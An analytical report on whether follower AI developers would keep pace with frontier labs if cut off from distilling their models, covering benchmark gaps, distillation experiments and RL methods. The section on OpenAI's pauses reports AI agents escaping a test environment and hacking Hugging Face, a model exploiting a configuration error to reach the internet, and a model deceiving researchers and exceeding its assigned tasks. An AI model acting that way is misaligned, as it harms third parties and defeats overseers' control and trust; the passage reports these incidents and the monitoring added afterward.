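A hypothetical example shows how a one-time delay differs from a slower pace. Two followers are each six months behind a leader that improves at a constant rate. When they lose access to the leader's models, one makes no progress for three months while it builds substitutes, then returns to its old speed. The other never stops, but from then on it takes seven and a half months to make the progress the leader made in six.

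| Months since the cut | Lag after a one-time delay | Lag at a slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 7.2 months |
| 12 | 9 months | 8.4 months |
| 24 | 9 months | 10.8 months |
| 36 | 9 months | 13.2 months |

The follower with the permanent problem has the smaller lag until month 15, when the two lags are equal. Researchers could not tell the two cases apart from a single measurement around then. They would have to repeat the measurement on several generations of models that followers trained after the cut. If the lag jumped and then stayed flat, the cut caused a one-time delay, but if it grew with each generation, the followers' pace had slowed.

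Skills that the leaders developed after the cut would give an earlier sign, because old data and older teachers can't help followers learn them. If followers took much longer to match these skills than earlier ones, and the difference did not shrink from one new skill to the next, their substitutes for the lost teacher would not be keeping up.

Chip restrictions could produce the same pattern, so the comparison should be between followers that have similar access to chips but depend on teachers to different degrees. If developers that had relied heavily on Claude lost ground to ByteDance after access was cut, losing Claude's outputs would be a more likely cause than a chip shortage that affected them all.

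## What earlier plateaus and the 2026 pauses show

The case that followers would catch up is based largely on forecasts, but past slowdowns among the leaders are a rough test of how much followers gain. The leaders' best public models barely improved for about a year after GPT-4, and again for a few months in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately paused some of their work.

### The year after GPT-4

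OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index, and by April 2024 the top score had risen by less than two points. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a plausible range of 121.5 to 134, so the frontier may have advanced a little more than that, or not at all. By comparison, the leaders gained about 15 points in under seven months of 2026.

Followers started far behind. Four months after GPT-4 came out, Meta's Llama 2 still trailed even the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The date when open-weight models first matched GPT-4 depends on the test. Three of the dates below come from *Open and Closed* (2026), a comparison by the technology research firm RedMonk, and one comes from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post about the WeirdML benchmark.

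| Test | What it contains | First open-weight match | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Llama | 13 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Llama | 13 |
| MMLU | 14,000 questions on many subjects | Qwen | 18 |
| WeirdML | 19 unusual machine-learning tasks | Llama 3 405B | 13 to 16 |

WeirdML gives two figures for the delay because its author could not test the original GPT-4. The oldest version that could take in enough text for the tasks dates from June 2023, 13 months before Meta released the 405B model. The delay from GPT-4's launch was 16 months.

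The 405B model matched GPT-4 but not the frontier, because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) had already done much better than GPT-4 on WeirdML. Even on the tests where Llama took only 13 months to match GPT-4, it did so at about the time the plateau ended. A year of near-standstill let followers close most of a large gap, but they did not overtake the leaders.

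Catching up in 13 to 18 months is slower than optimists might expect, but it doesn't contradict Gan's result that a heavily dependent follower needs about twice its lag to catch up. That rule would imply a starting lag of six and a half to nine months. Nobody seems to have measured the lag in March 2023, so the episode can't confirm the rule.

Meta was also an unusual follower because it could buy far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly a developer short of compute would have reached GPT-4's level at the time. Such a developer would have had an easier task later. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth as many, and scored 16 points higher. As methods improve and spread, a fixed level of ability takes less compute to reach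 every year. This supports the catch-up case for followers with less compute too, although the improved R1 came more than two years after GPT-4.

### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI ended the long period of GPT-4-class models with o1-preview, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. How close R1 came again depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, RedMonk found that R1 scored higher than any other model, open or closed, when it came out, though most of RedMonk's scores come from the developers. A few months later Google's Gemini made a big jump on the same test, and open models took almost a year to close the gap.

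DeepSeek's R1 was the first capable open reasoning model, but it did worse than the closed ones on WeirdML. OpenAI's o3 advanced the frontier further in April 2025, and DeepSeek's improved R1 in May still fell short of o1. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up with the o1 generation. WeirdML's author calls the conclusions tentative because they rest on very few models, but if the followers were learning mainly from one another, one would expect several of them to stop at about the same level.

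Epoch AI's scores show a second, shorter plateau in 2025. From mid-April to early August, the top score rose only from 147.3 for o3 to 147.4 for xAI's Grok 4. The table compares the best closed and open-weight models on six dates, using the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | o3, 147.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (May), 142.2 | 5.1 |
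| 25 July 2025 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 1.6 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 4.2 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 7.6 |
| 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 6.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |

While the frontier stalled, followers closed more than two thirds of the gap in two months. The remaining 1.6-point gap was well within the margin of error, so the best open-weight model may already have been as good as the best closed one. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5, and by November the gap was larger than it had been in May. Kimi K2.5 seems to have been the first open-weight model to score higher than o3, nine months after o3 came out.

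Followers gain on leaders that stand still, and they did so much faster in 2025 than in 2023. But they kept their gains only until the next leap, which came days later in one case and a few months later in the other. They lost them partly because neither plateau was a true stall. OpenAI was developing GPT-5 while the public rankings barely changed. The 2025 episode is therefore reasonable evidence of how fast followers catch up with a leader that stands still, at least when the gap is small, but poor evidence of how long they would stay level in a real stall.

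How quickly followers catch up also depends on the kind of advance the leaders make. Followers copied the basic idea behind o1 within months but took longer to match the improvements that came after it. The first four months alone would have suggested that followers could copy almost anything quickly.

### Saturated benchmarks

Sometimes a gap closes because the test has become too easy to separate the models, as with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RedMonk found that both open and closed models had more or less solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024 DeepSeek matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. Among small models, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 15% in July 2023, which RedMonk describes as basically guessing, and an IBM model of similar size scored 93% in May 2026.

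Nobody can score much above 96% on such a test, so a leader's score barely rises even if the leader keeps improving. Suppose that on an easy test the leader goes from 97% to 99% in a year and the follower from 88% to 97%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. On a harder test, the same two models might go from 30% to 70% and from 20% to 45%, widening the gap from 10 points to 25. Anyone who looked only at the easy test would think the follower had almost caught up.

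RedMonk's main finding therefore needs some care. It is that open models are matching closed ones faster and faster, and that no advantage in capability lasts. On the older tests RedMonk used, open models took 13 to 18 months to match GPT-4 and at most seven to match GPT-4o, with as few as two on HumanEval. But these tests were close to saturated by the time GPT-4o came out, so open models had a smaller gap to close. RedMonk admits that it left out harder, newer tests because they had too little history to show a trend.

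Its harder tests show a less steady pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real software problems, all the progress between May 2025 and early 2026 came from closed models. In February 2026, open and closed models clustered between 73% and 81%, and MiniMax matched Claude Opus 4.6 within a month. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored about 88%, while the best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was at about 81%.

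Test scores can also make followers look weaker than they are. The best closed models score around 90% on MATH and the best open ones 83%, but RedMonk thinks part of that gap may exist only because developers now report results on newer mathematics tests instead.

Scores would also converge if AI development as a whole reached a technical limit. A harder test can distinguish this from convergence caused by the test itself. When Artificial Analysis wrote one in October 2026, the gap in scores quadrupled, so most of the apparent convergence on the old version had come from the test.

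### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work in stages as it made each part safe.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run, and many other jobs involving its forthcoming Astra model were waiting for stricter security. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs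 on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Less than a week later, on 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that RL and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after they stopped. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6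 Luna during the pause.

In the same period, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company's milder explanation, that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

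Some of the burden will outlast the pauses. OpenAI now monitors all RL and evaluations that involve tools for its stronger models, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. A leader that permanently uses part of its compute for monitoring still advances, but a little more slowly.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's pause was still under way in early December. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and related work to projects such as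 alignment.

Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended general release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Its existing models remain available, including November's Claude Fable 5.2. The company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

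| What the company paused | Period | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Ended |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Ended |
| OpenAI: RL and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Ended |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Cancelled, and GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
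| Anthropic: pre-training of the next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Continuing |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced by 30 November | Continuing |

### Whether the pauses were long enough

None of these pauses was long enough to test whether followers would catch up. Even if a leader stopped completely, a follower in Gan's model would close only about a twentieth of the gap in 11 days and a sixth in six weeks. On the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap was 18 points in late November, that would be about 1 point and 3 points. A single new release on either side can change the gap by more than that.

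The leaders did not stop completely either. They paused at different times and kept releasing models, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index in November. A delay in pre-training affects public scores only from the time the delayed model would have come out. Anthropic's delay would therefore show up in 2027, if at all, and may not affect the overall frontier if Google or OpenAI releases a better model in the meantime.

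For followers, some of these measures are closer to an access cut than to a stall. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra internally, but no follower could train on its answers. If Anthropic finishes a new model and does not release it generally, it will have moved ahead while followers can still train only on the answers of older models. A follower would gain from the delay in training but lose from the delay in release, and nobody has yet measured which matters more.

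### Amodei's proposals

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints, at which a model of a certain ability would have to meet specific safety requirements before going further.

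In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a waiting period before developers may use a new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far set itself only 14 days, which UNN attributes to competition and investor pressure.

He also called six weeks a very substantial delay, in remarks quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. His reason was that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. But only Anthropic loses that time, and the American lead as a whole shrinks only if the other leading companies slow down too.

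A 14-day wait would slow a leader only slightly. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN. If a leader released a model every 51 days, the average that SemiAnalysis calculated for OpenAI and Anthropic, and got no help from AI for 14 of those days, it would make about 14% less progress between releases. The actual loss would be smaller because its researchers could keep using the previous model.

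A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the usual interval between releases, so leaders would always be doing research with a model at least one release old. That would slow them for as long as the rule lasted, and followers not subject to it could steadily narrow the gap. But the frontier would keep advancing, unlike in the two plateaus, when the best public models barely improved.

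## How much a teacher's outputs add

How much followers lose when a leader withholds a model depends on how much training on its outputs would have improved their models. No developer has published a direct test of this on a flagship model, but researchers have published smaller experiments, mostly in mathematics and with student models much weaker than any follower's best model. A few specialists have also estimated the effect from their experience training models.

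### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models it had trained on R1's worked answers. Four of them started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI uses them to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The sizes in the table include only the parameters a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
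|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, MATH is a broader collection of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

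On MATH, the student's size hardly matters until it gets very small. The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of R1's MATH score, but only 70% of its AIME score and 69% of its GPQA score. In its broader comparisons, Epoch AI requires a student to keep about 95% of its teacher's performance. Even the largest student, which uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, misses that standard on GPQA, where it keeps 87%.

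The savings in compute differ just as much. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score at least a hundredfold. These figures leave out the compute that DeepSeek spent on R1 itself, which a follower learning from another developer's model would not have to spend.

Epoch AI does not explain why the two savings are so far apart, but the knowledge each test requires is probably part of the reason. MATH problems mostly require school mathematics, which appears many times in even a small model's pre-training data. The small model isn't good at working through a problem in steps and checking them, but it can learn this from a teacher's examples. A GPQA question may depend on one particular chemical reaction, and if the student never stored that fact, training on R1's reasoning about other questions won't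 supply it. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. GPQA offers four choices per question, so the smallest student's 33.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

MATH is also an easier test. AIME requires little more knowledge than MATH, yet the smallest student scores only 28.9% on it. R1 scores so close to full marks on MATH that a much weaker student can come near it, which makes distillation look more powerful than it would on a harder test. A follower near the frontier wants its model to learn things it can't yet do, so the several-fold saving on GPQA is a better guide to its prospects than the hundredfold saving on MATH.

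In this experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on text that R1 had written, so a follower could do the same with any teacher whose reasoning it could read. Epoch AI classifies the experiment as distillation in the narrow sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities, though fine-tuning on text doesn't require them.

### Savings over a wider range of tasks

A distilled model can score well on a single benchmark without being broadly capable, so Epoch AI also looked for distilled models that had kept a wide range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open research model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, and better data or methods may explain some of the reduction in tokens, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

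OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, judging by how fast they run. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Epoch AI acknowledges that this comparison favors the smaller model, which does considerably worse on some other benchmarks.

These two cases are hard to combine into one figure. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. The saving was in tokens for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models, which may have trained on as many tokens as larger models, or more. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which is less than the tenfold difference in compute that many followers face. Epoch AI would also be surprised if a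 student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

### How much text a student needs

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each to distil R1, or about 4 billion tokens. Followers may have collected much more from Claude, though estimates of the amounts depend on a guess about the length of an average exchange. The figures for Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3, three public training sets, come from RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*.

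| Text | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | About 10 million | About 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 500 million | About 500 |
| R1's answers for its students (2025) | 800,000 | About 4 billion | About 5,000 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | About 10 billion | About 8,300 |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, by Epoch AI's estimate | At least 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 (assumed) |
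| MiniMax's and Moonshot's together, by Interconnects' estimate | Over 16 million | 150–400 billion | 10,000–25,000 (assumed) |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of examples grew about 20-fold and the number of tokens about 1,000-fold, because developers switched from short replies to long reasoning. The estimates for Claude assume much longer exchanges than the 1,000 tokens used earlier as an illustration, because a model working as an agent can write many pages in one session. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain three times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, so MiniMax had enough text under either assumption.

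DeepSeek may have been. Its 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens even at the longer lengths. At 10,000 tokens each, the 190 million exchanges by the companies in Anthropic's September disclosure would come to an implausibly large 1.9 trillion tokens, almost a hundred times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Either the average exchange was much shorter, or the companies used most of the text for something other than fine-tuning, such as filtering other data.

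Text on this scale is cheap for a developer that can get it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000 and 100 billion would cost $5 million, if the provider sold the reasoning along with the answers.

More text from a teacher does not guarantee a better student. Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and describes fitting them into a training recipe as a research problem in itself.

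### Lambert's estimates

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, has written extensively about how much distillation helps. In February 2026, responding to Anthropic's accusations, he said he thought DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He thought MiniMax and Moonshot had enough exchanges to improve their models' post-training meaningfully. Taking all three together, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve in post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as months of lag.

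By August, Lambert thought the effect was shrinking. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, which he published that month, does not quantify the uplift in benchmark points or months. The only quantity it gives is the size of fine-tuning sets, around a million prompts. Lambert adds that, contrary to a popular explanation for the summer's strongest open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon for Claude Fable 5 to have had much influence as their teacher, though it could help later models.

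He came closest to giving a figure in July, on the Interconnects podcast. He said that when a leader does unusually well in some niche, followers can use samples of its output to start producing their own training data, and so "gain a few months on a specific domain". In mathematics and programming, followers already have such data, and he thinks they face the same difficulty as the leaders, which is inventing problems hard enough for a model to learn from.

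His co-host, Florian Brand, asked how much better a student model would be if a developer fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens from the newest Claude instead of 10 million from an open model two generations older. This is the question that matters most for an access cut, and nobody outside the companies knows the answer. Brand doesn't expect a paper on it, because a developer would have to reveal how it had extracted Claude's reasoning.

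Some evidence suggests that a newer teacher may add little over an older one. The best open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and Lambert says that newer teachers such as GLM-5.2 have not produced a better one. If that were true in general, a follower would lose little by having only last year's teacher. But Lambert suspects that the students' mid-training data resembles QwQ's own so closely that a new teacher's style doesn't fit. In that case, a developer could still benefit from a newer teacher by redoing the mid-training, which large followers can afford to do.

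Lambert also argues that if distillation explained the strongest open models, every developer could catch up with Kimi K3 or GLM by training on their output, which anyone is allowed to collect. This hasn't happened, which shows that distillation alone is not enough but doesn't show that followers could do without it. Lambert opposes new restrictions on distillation, and a small effect from distillation would support that position.

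Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving and Lambert's estimate of a few months conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different cases. Epoch AI looks at students that got most of their reasoning ability from a teacher, while Lambert considers a developer that already has its own post-training and wants to add one skill. Most of today's leading followers are in the second position, so Lambert's smaller estimate probably fits them better.

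### Answers, summaries and full traces

Leaders that don't cut access completely can still limit what customers see. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a student model learns from different kinds of output. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on questions and final answers only, and others on summaries of the reasoning of three commercial models. They then tested the copies on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH.

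The best comparison for a student that saw complete reasoning traces is another of their experiments, in which the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter student of R1 from the first table.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before fine-tuning) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
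| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Full traces from the open 7-billion-parameter model | About 57% | About 15% |

On GSM8K the student learned almost nothing from bare answers but a great deal from summaries. On MATH the summaries added 1 to 5 points to the gain from answers alone. The scores before fine-tuning are suspiciously low, given that a larger Llama model from 2023 had scored 15% on GSM8K. The untuned student probably failed to present its answers in the format the marking required, so part of the gain may come from learning that format.

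Hiding the trace therefore hurts a follower very little on these tests if a summary remains. Students trained on full traces scored 2 to 5 points higher on GSM8K than those trained on summaries, and on MATH the difference was within the spread between the three commercial teachers. If the provider shows only the answer, the follower loses about 50 points on GSM8K. However, the full traces came from an open teacher much weaker than the commercial ones that supplied the summaries. Complete traces from Claude or GPT might have raised the student's score above 57%, in which case hiding them would hurt a follower more than these results suggest.

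GSM8K also makes summaries look better than they would on harder problems. The solution to a school problem takes a few lines, so a summary can include all of it. A frontier model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a research-level question, and a summary leaves out nearly everything the model tried. Lambert thinks a model's answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, and says followers get the hidden reasoning by making the API behave in ways its owner did not intend. Allouah and colleagues also mention trace inversion, a method in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers, then fine-tuned students on the reconstructions.

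#### Spoiling the trace

A provider could also show the trace but make it less useful to a student. Antidistillation sampling, a method by Savani and colleagues, does this with a small model that stands in for the student. As the teacher writes, it avoids words that would help the stand-in improve. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper version that multiplies the two models' probabilities:

released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (small model's probability)^γ.

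As γ increases, the teacher keeps more to text that the small model might have written anyway, and a student has little to learn from such text.

They tested both methods on GSM8K with two kinds of student. An ordinary student weights every example equally. An adaptive student estimates how much each example would reduce its errors on separate problems, v, and weights the example in proportion to e^(ηv). With η = 1 and three examples whose v is 0, 1 and 2, the weights are about 9%, 24% and 67%, so the spoiled examples have little effect on the student.

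| Teacher's output | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Multiplied probabilities | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the adaptive student, the defences reduce the follower's gain by 5 to 8 points. The provider's own model loses about 5 points of accuracy and takes at least 60% longer to generate text, which is a poor trade-off for a company that sells its model to customers. The real protection is probably weaker, because a determined follower could do more than reweight, for example by choosing better questions.

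Another defence seemed to work much better, but the student did badly because it saw little more than answers, as in the experiment with the commercial models. Ma and colleagues (2026) rewrote a teacher's traces and reported that the student's score fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues examined the published data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2.

#### From a tiny student to a flagship

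Some differences between the 3-billion-parameter student and a follower's flagship make the experiment overstate the value of a teacher's outputs, and others make it understate that value. The student trained on at most 5 to 6 million tokens, because the researchers used about 5,000 problems from each test and capped the open teacher's traces at about 1,000 tokens. R1's students trained on roughly 700 times as much text, and the smallest of them, with half as many parameters, reached 84% on MATH, compared with 15% here. The starting models also differ, but most followers could collect far more than 5,000 traces, so this experiment probably understates what full access is worth to them.

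On the other hand, a flagship model can already do what the tiny student was learning to do. The best open models, for example, have had little left to gain on GSM8K since 2024. Their developers want help with tasks their own models fail, and a teacher's worked answers are valuable only on tasks where the teacher succeeds. Each token therefore contains less that is new to a flagship. But a larger student can retain more of its training data, because it is less likely to run out of parameters.

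These experiments also stop after fine-tuning, whereas a follower goes on to large-scale RL. RL could widen an early advantage if that advantage lets the model start on harder tasks, or erase it if both versions would have ended up equally capable. No published comparison shows which happens.

### Why imitation weakens on long tasks

A student that only imitates its teacher can fail a task of several hundred steps because of one mistake. The teacher's examples cover the situations that the teacher gets into, but the student makes different mistakes, which lead it into situations that none of the examples show. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, gives this as a reason to doubt that followers can copy frontier models simply by querying them, citing a 2011 paper on imitation learning by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell.

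Suppose the teacher's records show it repairing a program. It opens the right file, changes a line and runs the tests, which pass. The student copies this routine but opens the wrong file. The tests fail with a message that was not in its training examples, and none of those examples shows how to work out that the change was in the wrong place and undo it. The student may keep editing that file until it runs out of time.

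If the student has a probability ε of leaving the teacher's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that it leaves at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

| Steps in the task | Leaves the path at 1% of steps | Leaves the path at 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |

A student that follows its teacher at 99% of steps does almost as well as the teacher on ten-step tasks, but on a 300-step task it is almost certain to depart at some point from what the teacher would do. If the same student recovered from nine out of ten departures, only 0.1% of its steps would lead to a lasting one (the right-hand column), and it would fail about a quarter of the 300-step tasks instead of nearly all of them.

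Without recovery, the damage also grows faster than the length of the task, because every step after the first slip is off the path. A student with a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step spends an average of about 5 steps off the path in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many.

The formula is too pessimistic in some respects. A student that departs from its teacher's path may have found another good one. Reasoning traces also contain some recoveries, since a reasoning model often writes down a false start and then tries something else. In the examples that Allouah and colleagues print, the unaltered teacher's traces include hesitation, other approaches and rechecked arithmetic, while the version with multiplied probabilities leaves most of this out. A provider's summary is likely to omit these examples of recovery too, so hiding the traces probably hurts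 a follower more on long tasks than one would expect from the GSM8K scores.

A teacher can help a student learn to recover from mistakes if it responds to the student's own attempts. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the student acts, the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on those answers. The process then repeats. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation, which also corrects the student's own attempts.

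On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which a closed model doesn't provide. A follower could roughly substitute for it by sending the closed model the student's unfinished, failing attempts and training the student on the continuations. But this requires access to the teacher during training, because stored answers won't cover the mistakes a later student makes. Losing access would therefore set followers back more on long tasks than on short ones, where old examples remain useful.

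Taboga points out that a distilled model can approach the leaders' benchmark scores without having learned to recover from its mistakes. This could explain why AISI found followers further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, although AISI could not tell what caused the difference. Kimi K3 fits this explanation less well. Taboga reports that it came second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos. If imitation alone is as fragile as the formula implies, Moonshot must have taught K3 to recover in some other way, most likely through RL on K3's own attempts.

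## What followers' own reinforcement learning has achieved

A follower can train its model on worked answers bought from a teacher model, but reinforcement learning (RL) requires the follower's model to make its own attempts. If followers lost access to frontier models, RL would be their main way to gain skills that no available teacher has. Their publications since January 2025 give some idea of how much they could gain from it.

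### How a model learns from checked answers

When a program can check each answer, developers call the method RL from verifiable rewards. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out DeepSeek's procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*:

1. The developer picks a question that a program can check, such as a competition problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with tests.
2. The model writes 16 attempts. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
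3. The program checks every attempt. A correct one scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. DeepSeek also rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
4. The training software works out each attempt's advantage, which is (score − average of the 16) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16).
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities keeps training stable.
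6. The updated model starts again on new questions.

DeepSeek calls this Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Leaving out the reward for format, the advantages depend only on how many of the 16 attempts are correct:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
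| 16 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed. If only one succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, which helps if the reasoning was sound and does harm if the model reached the answer by luck.

On a hard question, most groups contain no successes. The table gives the chance of at least one success in groups of 16 and in the groups of 128 that Microsoft uses.

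| The model's success rate | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Microsoft trains its model only on problems the model already solves in at least 10% of attempts, so a lone success is not enough. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model first makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the company drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them are correct. It then collects the full 128 attempts and drops the problem unless between 10% and 80% are correct, because attempts that nearly all fail or nearly all succeed give little signal. Harder problems become usable as the model improves.

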